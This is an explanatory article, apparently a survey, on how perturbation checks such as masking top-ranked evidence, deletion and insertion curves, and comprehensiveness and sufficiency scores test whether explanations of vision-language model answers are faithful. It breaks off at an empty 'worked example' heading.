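# Perturbation checks for explanations of vision-language models: what a high-confidence claim requires

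## What does it mean for an explanation of a vision-language model to be faithful?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and some text and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and get back "yes" or "no". People use these models to read charts, describe scenes for users who cannot see well and draft radiology reports, and they often want to know what an answer was based on. An explanation names certain image regions, words or visual facts as the basis for the answer. It is faithful if the model's output did depend on them.

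A perturbation check tests whether an explanation is faithful by removing or altering the evidence it names, running the model again and looking at whether the output changes. The conclusions that such a check can support depend on how a vision-language model gets from an image to an answer.

### From image to answer

According to *LRCP* (2026), most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer.

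The encoder first cuts the image into patches, small squares that the model handles as single input units. A typical patch measures 16 by 16 pixels (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The encoder flattens each patch into a row of numbers, maps that row to a vector, and runs the vectors through a transformer, the kind of network behind almost every current language model. The transformer's central operation is attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others. The output is a sequence of visual tokens.

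Patch and token sizes vary between models. The encoder in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) divides the image into patches 14 pixels square, and the model then groups neighbouring patch features in fours. Its successor, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. With 14-pixel patches and that grouping, an image 448 pixels square yields 1,024 patches and 256 visual tokens. Each token then covers a square 28 pixels wide, and a heat map with one score per token can show no finer detail. Attention has also already mixed information between patches, so the token at the racket's position carries information about the rest of the picture, and a high score on that token is not quite the same as a high score on the pixels there.

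The words of the question become tokens as well. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, set out the next steps. The model joins the visual tokens and the question's tokens into one sequence, and the language model produces the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model then takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. If F<sup>v</sup> stands for the visual tokens and F<sup>t</sup> for the question's tokens, the probability of a whole answer Y with tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>L</sub> is the product of the steps:

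$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

For a yes/no question most of this boils down to one number. *AnswerMap* (2026), which introduces a method for drawing heat maps from a model's answers, compares only the logits of the two labels:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", the probability of "yes" relative to "no" is about 0.88. This probability matters because it can change while the printed answer stays the same. For example, if it drops from 0.98 to 0.70, the model still answers "yes".

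Longer answers raise a further difficulty because their tokens do not all depend equally on the image. In Bousselham and colleagues' example, "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", the words "woman", "floral" and "dress" refer to things in the picture, whereas "the" and "is" serve a grammatical role, and the preceding words may be enough to predict them. Anyone who asks what an answer depended on therefore has to specify which part of the answer they mean.

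### Attributions and written explanations

Explanations of VLM answers come in two kinds. An attribution is a score for each patch or word for how much the output depended on it, and people usually see it as a heat map laid over the image. Researchers compute attributions in at least five ways:

- Attention methods collect the weights with which the model mixed its tokens, sometimes combining them across layers to estimate how information flowed from each patch to the output.
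- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output score would respond to a tiny change in each input or internal value.
- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, sharing it out among the inputs.
- Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the output moves.
- Prompting methods ask the model itself to identify the region that supports its answer.

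The families of explanation methods are not sharply separated. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classifies relevance propagation as an attention method, while *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) groups it with gradient methods. DEX-AR fits both families because it takes gradients with respect to attention weights. Perturbation is one way to make a heat map, and it is also the way to test any heat map, whatever method made it.

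Explanation scores can measure different things even when their heat maps look alike. *AnswerMap* sorts them by what the value of one cell in the map records. Attention and gradient-based relevance record routing, meaning where information went. Occlusion, which greys out one cell at a time, records whether the answer needed that cell given everything else in view. *AnswerMap*'s own method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, prompts the model with each band alone to say whether it contains the thing in question, and multiplies the row and column probabilities. Its scores record whether a strip of the image is enough by itself. Attention in particular is not safe evidence that a prediction depends on a region. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) points out that a region can draw high attention even though masking it makes no difference to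 the prediction.

A written explanation is the set of reasons a model gives in words, before or after its answer. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask for the answer first and then the reasons, in the same conversation. In one of their examples, the model justifies its answer about a racket by citing the stringed hitting surface. Words can pick out a single property in this way, whereas a heat map over the same spot doesn't show whether the model relied on the strings, the colour or the outline. A sentence doesn't mark an exact region, but it can still be tested against the image. Ding and colleagues do this by editing the strings out of the picture and asking again, so *AnswerMap* goes too far in concluding that nothing in a written explanation can be tested against the image.

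### Faithful and plausible

The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language models. Research on VLMs has since adopted these definitions. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's "true reasoning process".

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no formal definition of a model's reasoning process. A perturbation check tests something narrower, which is what inputs the output depended on. Two models could depend on the same patches but process them differently, and even extensive masking of the image might not distinguish them. For heat maps, the narrower notion is the right one. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others, which is a claim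 about dependence.

Suppose a VLM is asked whether an image contains a tennis racket. It answers "yes", and the heat map highlights the racket. The map is plausible, since most people would find it convincing, but it is unfaithful if the model would also have answered "yes" with the racket painted out and with a blank image. Looking at the map would not reveal this. A model can learn to answer this way in training because people who write questions about pictures mostly ask about things that are in them, so "yes" is likely to be correct.

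Current models do behave like this. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) shows that a VLM can answer "yellow" when the bananas in the picture are visibly another colour. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put visual questions from 20 categories to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, giving plausible written explanations of images that did not exist.

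An explanation can also be faithful but look wrong. Suppose the model had learned to answer "yes" from a sports agency's watermark in the corner of the photograph. A heat map highlighting the watermark would look like a mistake, but it would be faithful because it shows what the model relied on. It would also be far more useful than a plausible but unfaithful map to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

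Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels of the correct evidence, because both measure agreement with what a person expects. They also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. Suppose an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with it because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights would show nothing about how the model decided.

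A human-drawn box shows where an object is, but not whether the model used it. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) treat a human-drawn box around a tennis racket as an ideal explanation of a model's answer to "Is there a tennis racket?" When they mask the image in the order that this explanation implies, the model's confidence hardly changes. They conclude that the test is at fault because it penalizes a perfect explanation. They may be right, since the model may have had enough information in the words as well as in the picture. But the result is equally consistent with a model that ignored the racket.

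### Necessity and sufficiency

"Depended on" is ambiguous because evidence can be necessary or sufficient for an answer. Evidence is necessary if removing it, and nothing else, changes the answer. It is sufficient if the answer stays the same when only that evidence is kept. The distinction long predates machine learning, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces it through the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Lewis to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's work on causation. For ordinary classifiers, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing only the feature in question and counting how often the output changes. It measures sufficiency by holding that feature fixed and letting all the others vary.

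With a photograph, this means hiding only the racket, or hiding everything except the racket. The result of one test does not determine the result of the other. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities of a "yes" answer to "Is there a tennis racket?" in four cases.

| Case | Whole picture | Without the racket | Racket alone | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a racket on a bare floor | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
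| Match in progress, court and net in view | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Small, blurred racket in the hand of someone in a garden | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Model that answers "yes" to every such question | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the close-up, the racket is both necessary and sufficient. In the match, it is sufficient but not necessary, because the model gives the same answer from the court and the net. In the garden, it is necessary but not sufficient, because removing it flips the answer, but on its own it is a smudge that the model cannot identify without the hand and arm around it. In the last row, the racket passes the sufficiency test because it yields "yes" on its own, but this is misleading, since a patch of sky or no picture at all would also yield "yes". A sufficiency result therefore means little until someone has checked what the model outputs when the image is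 blank or missing.

The match also shows how two heat maps can disagree even when each accurately reflects what its method measures. Occlusion would give the racket a score near zero, since the model can reach the same answer without it. A method like *AnswerMap*'s, which shows the model parts of the image in isolation, could score it highly. Jacovi and Goldberg note that trust in heat maps depends on the assumption that parts of an input contribute independently, which does not hold here.

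Real models sometimes show both relations at once, at least to a degree. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studies eleven open models on images that contradict the model's expectations. Degrading the contradicting object can change whether the model's answer matches the image or the expectation, while degrading an equal area elsewhere does not. Restoring only that object in an otherwise blurred image makes the model rely more on the image.

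Ding and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency by whether the edited scene still supports the answer, and they set aside what happens inside the model. If an editor removes every racket from the image of the match, "yes" becomes a wrong answer, so the racket was necessary by their definition, but it was not necessary by the table's definition because the model still answers "yes". Both usages are reasonable, but a result under one does not carry over to the other.

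### High-confidence claims

Someone who has a heat map in hand can make at least three claims about it, and they differ a good deal in strength.

1. The map highlights the racket.
2. The map is consistent with use of the racket.
3. The model answered "yes" because of the racket.

The first claim describes a picture, so anyone can check it by looking. The second adds only that the map is consistent with the model having used the racket. If the map highlights the racket, both claims are true in all four rows of the table, including the row where the model ignores the image.

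The third is a high-confidence claim, an unhedged statement that the model's answer depended on the evidence cited. "High-confidence" describes the person making the claim, not the model's own probability, which is 0.98 in the last row even though the claim is false there. Read as a claim of necessity, it implies that the model would no longer answer "yes" if the racket were hidden, which may never have been tested. This is true for the close-up and the garden but not for the match, where one can say at most that the racket alone would have been enough.

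A claim of faithfulness also needs a stated scope. Jacovi and Goldberg call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of it, either for particular models and tasks or for particular inputs. A method that is usually faithful on sports photographs may still fail on one of them, so a good average on other images only indirectly supports a claim about one model's output on one image, such as "The answer depended on the racket."

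## Why does a strong claim need a perturbation check?

If we say that a model answered "yes" because of the racket in a photograph, we are making a claim about how it would answer if only the racket were removed. Many heat maps come from a single run on the original photograph, so they don't show how the model would answer without the racket.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. "The answer depended on this region" means that the answer would change if the region changed.
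2. A heat map from a single run describes that run. It records, for example, where the attention weights were large.
3. Two models can produce the same answer and the same map for the original photograph but different answers once the racket has gone.
4. The map therefore leaves the claim open, and someone has to run the model on an altered photograph to settle it.

Defenders of gradient methods can object to the second step, because a gradient does describe the effect of a change, namely a tiny one. But removing a racket is a large change, and slopes are a poor guide to large changes. The yes/no probability shows why. If z is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", the slope of the probability p is

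$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

At p = 0.98, the slope of p with respect to z is only about 0.02. If hiding the racket lowers z by 6, extending that slope predicts a fall of about 0.12, to 0.86. The actual probability would be about 0.11, and the answer would flip to "no". Many gradient methods avoid the flattening at the last step by using the logit instead of the probability, but the earlier layers are also nonlinear.

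### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a general version of this argument about the internals of language models. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them. The lowest rung covers association, or whether A goes together with B. The next covers intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The highest covers counterfactuals, or whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

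A simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from the internal values of BERT, an early transformer language model, with more than 97% accuracy. But when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. BERT hardly needed this information, so the classifier's accuracy was not enough to show that BERT works with parts of speech.

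Claims that go beyond their evidence in this way seem to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods supported. The figure is rough because a verb like "encodes" can express a causal claim or just be the field's usual wording.

Joshi and colleagues put attribution methods on the rung of association and changes to a model's input on the rung of intervention. This seems right for attention maps but would be too strict for occlusion, which is an intervention by their own definition.

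A high-confidence claim about one answer to one photograph belongs on the counterfactual rung. Joshi and colleagues regard this rung as very hard to reach, because it requires a model of what stays fixed when something changes. Most of this difficulty goes away when the change is to a VLM's input. If the model always takes the most likely token, running it again with only the racket hidden holds everything else fixed. If it samples tokens, one can compare the probabilities instead. "Without the racket" is still ambiguous, because covering the racket with a grey rectangle, blurring it and painting background over it are different changes, and the model may respond differently to each. The check therefore supports the claim only for the change actually made.

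Here is what the ladder requires in the case of the racket:

| Claim | Rung | Evidence it needs | Matching check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map highlights the racket. | None | The map | Look at it |
| Rackets tend to score highly when the model answers "yes". | Association | Maps and answers for many photographs | Compare the scores for "yes" and "no" answers |
| Hiding rackets tends to change this model's answers. | Intervention | Answers for many photographs with and without their rackets | Mask the rackets, then mask random regions of equal size |
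| This answer needed the racket. | Counterfactual | The answer for this photograph without the racket | Mask the racket and rerun |
| The racket alone was enough for this answer. | Counterfactual | The answers for the racket alone and for a blank picture | Mask everything else, then mask everything |
| Nothing but the racket mattered. | Counterfactual | Answers with every other part changed, singly and together | Rarely practical |

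Showing that an answer needed the racket does not show that nothing else mattered, though the two are easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues describe the same mistake in research on model internals, where finding one set of components that produces a behaviour does not rule out others.

### What happens when researchers check

Many people who use explanations never check them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small. Skipping the check would be fairly safe if a model's output nearly always depended on the obvious evidence.

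It often isn't. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six VLMs on three benchmarks of visual perception. For each question, Zhang took the main noun phrase, used a detection model to find the matching object, blurred it, and compared the VLM's next-token probabilities before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

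$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{blur}}(y)}$$

Zhang called a sample insensitive if this value was below 0.05. For a yes/no answer, a drop in probability from 0.98 to 0.90 gives a value of about 0.05. By this standard, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

Zhang concludes that the models ignored the visual evidence on these samples. On a set of 83 insensitive samples, a classifier reading the vision encoder's output could tell blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the model's top token changed on only 2% to 11%. As with BERT, the information was present but had little effect. But a classifier can detect a blur even when the object is still recognisable, and the rest of the picture may have been enough for the answer. Another of Zhang's results fits this last possibility. In a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring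 the whole image cut the insensitive share from about 42% to 6%, so the model did use the picture but didn't depend on that part in particular. On either reading, the claim "the answer needed this object" would have been false for a large share of the samples.

Zhang's study starts from the object in the question, while other researchers have masked the regions that a map ranks highest. *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced ICoT, a prompting method that picks the most attended parts of an image and inserts them into the model's reasoning during generation. In *AIMCoT*, Li and Ma (2025) tested whether those parts matter by hiding them. The table shows the change in performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions, averaged over four VLMs.

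| Regions hidden | M3CoT | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.05% | −0.03% |
| 20 | −0.11% | −0.08% |
| 30 | −0.36% | −0.26% |
| 50 | −0.73% | −0.55% |

The numbers in the left-hand column are almost certainly counts, not percentages. Li and Ma refer to the "top" N regions, and an earlier version of their experiment hid 1, 5, 10 and 20. The regions are probably small. They can't be the blocks used in Li and Ma's own method, which divides the image into a four-by-four grid of only 16 cells, whereas ICoT selects between 32 and 256 patches. If each region is one patch, 50 regions make up about 5% of the 1,024 patches in Chameleon-7B, one of the four models. A small effect from hiding 5% of an image is much less striking than a small effect from hiding half of it.

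Even so, the result counts against a strong claim. It would have been wrong to say that the models' correct answers generally needed the 50 most attended regions. The result does not show that the models ignored the image, because most of it was probably still visible, and Li and Ma describe highly attended regions as often redundant. It also does not show that few answers changed, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong in the accuracy score. ICoT averaged only about 42% on M3CoT across the four models, and an answer that was already wrong cannot lower the score. The published figures also include no random control, which would apply the same masking to randomly chosen regions, so they don't show whether the attended regions mattered more than others.

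Part of the explanation may be that attention fell on the wrong parts of the image. In one of Li and Ma's examples, the question is which restaurant served a meal. The name appears on the rim of a ramen bowl, but the most attended patches are scattered elsewhere. In samples of 500 questions from each benchmark, ICoT's regions substantially overlapped the objects named in the question and answer only 18.7% of the time on M3CoT and 24.3% on ScienceQA. On its own, this would only show that the maps differ from people's judgments of which regions matter.

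Some attention maps pass a perturbation check. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM with a component for locating visual evidence. Masking the regions that component attended to most cut accuracy on V\* Bench, a test of finding details in images, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered for this model and benchmark.

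A map's sharpness is little reason to trust it. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was right, across 3,090 examples from three families of small VLMs. Attention still mattered, since masking the highest-ranked 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. A correct answer is not the same as a faithful map, but since sharpness barely predicted correctness, there is no obvious reason to expect it to predict faithfulness any better.

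A method's record on one kind of question isn't enough to support a strong claim either. *AnswerMap* reports a test in which researchers greyed out the 12.5% of the image ranked highest by each map and counted how many correct answers changed. TextVQA's questions are about writing in pictures, while GQA's are about objects and how they relate.

| Region greyed out | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*'s own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
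| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention (best layer) | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The same kind of attention map from the same model did better than chance on TextVQA but slightly worse than a random region on GQA. A user could not have known this from looking at the GQA maps.

A model can also attend to the right region without making full use of it. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), VLMs often attend to the relevant evidence in their deeper layers and still answer wrongly. Highlighting that evidence improved their answers, which suggests that the models had been underusing it.

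### Maps that move, and maps that don't

The cases so far involve ordinary images. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports results for images altered too slightly for people to notice. The model's predictions stayed almost the same, but its heat maps shifted towards irrelevant parts of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after the alteration was only about half of their combined area. The shift was much smaller on Flickr30k, another collection.

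The experiment used CLIP models, which match images with captions and do not write answers. The maps showed how similar each image patch was to a caption, so the result may not carry over to attention maps from a VLM that generates text. A stable prediction also doesn't prove that a changed map is unfaithful. The model could have used different evidence to reach the same label after the alteration, so the new map might be accurate. Masking the old and new areas in both versions of the image would help test this. The experiment does show that a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a reliable map.

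Similar doubts predate today's VLMs. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for saliency maps, the heat maps researchers draw for image classifiers. One check replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should then change a great deal. Joshi and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that saliency maps could remain stable. A map that remains stable under this check is poor evidence of what the trained network relied on.

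Failing a sanity check counts against an explanation method more than passing one counts in its favor, because a map can change with the model's parameters and still highlight the wrong region. The check changes the model but not the photograph, so it can't show that a particular answer depended on the racket in it.

### Is the test circular?

Occlusion makes its heat maps with the same operation that a perturbation check uses to test them, so the check doesn't seem to be an independent test of occlusion.

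A claim about a single region, such as that the answer needed the racket, is about what happens when that region is hidden. If occlusion has already hidden the racket and the answer changed, the perturbation check is complete, and running it again would add nothing.

An occlusion explanation can fail a check that hides several regions together, because occlusion scores each cell while all the others remain visible. In the photograph of the match, the net and the court would each score near zero, although hiding both along with the racket might well change the answer.

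The results in *AnswerMap* partly support this. Occlusion came second on both benchmarks, behind the paper's own method, which scores strips of the image in isolation. More favourable settings may explain some of that method's lead. On TextVQA, occlusion changed 49.0% of answers with blur and 48.8% with grey, so its success did not depend on using the same grey square for the map and the test.

The objection is stronger against methods that search directly for the mask that lowers the model's score most. Because these methods optimise the deletion score itself, the mask they find may disrupt the model without covering the evidence for the answer. Using deletion to rank them against methods that did not use that score would be unfair. A better test would use a different operation, such as keeping only the highlighted region, or a different replacement for the deleted region.

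### What if the map only suggests hypotheses?

People also use heat maps just to decide where to look next. Suppose a map highlights a watermark, so an engineer crops the watermark out and reruns the model. The engineer doesn't need to check the map before guessing that the watermark matters, because the evidence comes from the rerun. Joshi and colleagues similarly concede that a method which merely works in practice might suffice for exploration, though not where safety depends on knowing when it will stop working.

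Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. They are therefore less willing to accept the broader view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), that interpretability methods should be judged by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. A map that helps engineers find watermarks in sports photographs may be worth having for that reason alone, but that does not show what a model relied on in a chest X-ray, where Xiong and colleagues found that eleven attribution methods failed.

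An attention map should beat chance even if it is used only as a source of guesses, but the one *AnswerMap* tested on GQA did about as well as picking regions at random. Engineers have to run perturbation checks on a sample of images to find out whether attention maps beat chance, even if nobody checks each map afterwards.

The defence also works only if everyone treats the map as a guess. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 respondents gave enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations, which is hard to reconcile with offering the map as an untested hypothesis. A doctor who sees part of a lung highlighted beside a diagnosis will naturally take the highlighted area as the reason for the diagnosis. The map then supports a high-confidence claim, even if its developer didn't intend one.

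## How does masking the top evidence work?

The most direct perturbation check hides the evidence that an explanation ranks highest and measures what happens to the model's answer. This is counterfactual masking, so called because the aim is to learn what the model would have answered without that evidence. For one photograph and one question, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer word for word, along with the probability of each token in it.
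2. Rank the patches from the highest attribution to the lowest. If the explanation also scores the words of the question, rank those too, in a list of their own or in one list with the patches.
3. Hide the top fraction k of the list, for example the top 20%.
4. Run the model on the altered input and compute the probability of the answer recorded in step 1.
5. Go back to the full input and do the reverse. Keep the top fraction k, hide everything else, and compute the probability of the recorded answer again.

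Running the same steps on randomly chosen patches gives a control.

It matters where in the model the evidence is hidden, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Deleting the racket's visual tokens after encoding could leave traces of the racket in the tokens around it. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by blurring the chosen parts of the picture and rerunning the encoder at every step. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) also hide evidence before it reaches the encoder. Their models also take in sound and video, where cutting out one second would shift everything after it, so they replace the hidden segment with silence or black frames of the same length.

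### Why score the original answer?

In step 4, the researcher feeds the recorded answer back into the model one token at a time and reads off the probability of each next token, rather than asking for a new answer. This is called teacher forcing. Most recent VLM studies that mask evidence use it, including the two above and *Saliency-R1* (2026), which scores a model's own response while removing the highest-ranked pixels.

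*OmniConfess* (2026) gives a formal reason for it. Let x be the full input, r the evidence under test, and x∖r the input without it. Let y be the original answer and y′ a new answer that the model generates from x∖r. The difference between their log-probabilities splits exactly into two parts:

$$\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y' \mid x \setminus r) = \big[\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x \setminus r)\big] + \big[\ln p(y \mid x \setminus r) - \ln p(y' \mid x \setminus r)\big]$$

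The first bracket is the effect of hiding the evidence while the words stay the same, and the second is the effect of changing the words. Keeping y fixed removes the second bracket, so any remaining change comes from hiding the evidence.

Comparing the wording of two answers is also hard. Bousselham and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a bird a "coucal" before masking and "a bird" afterwards. The second answer is still correct, but a measure based on shared words would penalise it heavily. A measure based on similar meaning might barely change, even though the model no longer names the species.

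Their own solution scores the correct answer from the dataset, which doesn't quite explain the model's answer. If the model had called the coucal a crow, the probability of "coucal" would show what supported the right answer, but the user wants to know what supported "crow". Yuan and colleagues instead score the model's own response, whether or not it is correct.

The most obvious drawback of keeping the response fixed is that the check no longer shows what the model would generate with the evidence masked. If the probability of "coucal" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, "coucal" may still be the most likely answer, or "crow" may now be more likely.

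Masking can also mislead when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose a response reads "The man is wearing a cap with a badge, so he is a police officer." If someone hides the cap but leaves the first half of the sentence in place, the model can still get "police officer" from its own words. The answer will then seem not to depend on the cap, even though the cap prompted those words. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) provides evidence that earlier text influences models in this way. Researchers edited a VLM's earlier response and then had the model reflect on it. Deleting the passages that stated evidence affected the model's answer preferences more than deleting the same amount of other text.

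The prompt also has to stay the same. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt tells the model to reason but the researcher reads the answer labels' probabilities immediately, probability moves from the labels to words that begin reasoning, such as "First" and "Let". The labels' relative probabilities also change, so rescaling them to sum to one does not recover the model's original decision. A drop measured at that point could have little to do with the answer the model would have reached after reasoning.

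When the model can be run freely, it makes sense both to score the fixed response to measure the effect of the evidence and to generate a new response to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Scores for a single mask

The simplest score is the probability drop:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

It works for "yes" and "no" but not for long answers, whose probability is a product of many factors. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so no drop can be larger than that. Researchers therefore take logarithms and average over the T tokens of the answer:

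$$\Delta_{\log} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid x \setminus r, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here y<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before token t, and Δ<sub>log</sub> is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. The perplexity after masking divided by the perplexity before masking equals the exponential of Δ<sub>log</sub>, so this ratio and Δ<sub>log</sub> can each be computed from the other.

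Averaging the drop in log-probability over every token in an answer can hide a large effect on one important word. If an answer has 20 tokens and masking affects only "racket", whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the average drop is 0.055 nats per token. In Yan and colleagues' tests on one model, hiding the two highest-ranked of 15 document excerpts lowered the log-probability by 0.351 nats per token more than hiding two random ones. When they hid the highest-ranked 20% of seconds in video, the extra drop was only 0.016, which they attribute to neighbouring seconds showing much the same thing.

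One remedy is to score less text at a time. Yan and colleagues also hide the evidence for a single sentence and check that this sentence is affected more than the others in the response. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) scores only words that name objects. On an eight-billion-parameter model, hiding the 30% of the image ranked highest by the paper's own maps lowered the log-probability of these words by 2.27 nats, cutting their probability to about a tenth of its original value. With maps from CAM, an older method, the drop was 0.48 nats.

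An answer flip is a yes-or-no score. It equals 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{flip} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x \setminus r) \neq \hat{y}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ŷ is the answer the model gives. For a fixed set of options, this is the one with the highest probability. Flips are easy to understand, but they miss a fall from 0.98 to 0.60 and register a fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

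Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the passages behind their predictions, defines them as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

where p(y | r) is the probability when the model sees only the highlighted evidence. Comprehensiveness is thus the probability drop under another name. A high value is good because it means the evidence mattered. For sufficiency a low value is good, because it means little was lost by keeping only the evidence. A negative value of either means that the model became more confident after the masking. On film reviews, highlights from the perturbation method LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random highlights.

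Describing the match photograph in the first section's table requires both scores, because the racket's comprehensiveness is only 0.03 but its sufficiency is an excellent 0.01.

The definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness vary between papers. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that a high value is good. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* follows the comprehensiveness framework but measures the drop in accuracy over a whole benchmark instead of the drop in probability for one answer. Readers need to see each paper's formula before comparing numbers from two papers.

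### Deletion and insertion curves

All of these scores depend on k. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, reduced that dependence by hiding more and more of the image in order of importance and plotting the probability of the original label against the share hidden. They called this deletion. Their insertion test starts from an image stripped of detail and restores the most important pixels first. The summary score for each is the area under its curve:

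$$A_{\text{del}} = \int_0^1 p(y \mid x \setminus r_q)\,dq, \qquad A_{\text{ins}} = \int_0^1 p(y \mid r_q)\,dq$$

where r<sub>q</sub> is the top fraction q of the ranking. A small deletion area is good, since the probability collapses as soon as the important pixels go. A large insertion area is good, since the probability recovers as soon as they return. The idea behind deletion is a little older. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, credit it to Samek and colleagues (2015), and insertion to Petsiuk and colleagues.

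In practice, researchers mask in steps and average the results. Gevaert and colleagues class the deletion and insertion tests, which start with the most important pixels, as checks on the top of the ranking. They check the bottom with reversed versions that start with the least important pixels.

Deletion and insertion favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that sharply pick out a few important regions do better on deletion. Insertion begins with almost nothing, so a more spread-out map does better by restoring secondary information early. Deletion is preferable, according to the paper, because its early steps stay close to the real image. A method can therefore beat another on one test and lose to it on the other without either result being a mistake.

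The direction of the scores is also easy to misread. Bousselham and colleagues plot perplexity, which rises as the model becomes less sure, so in their results a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good.

### A worked example

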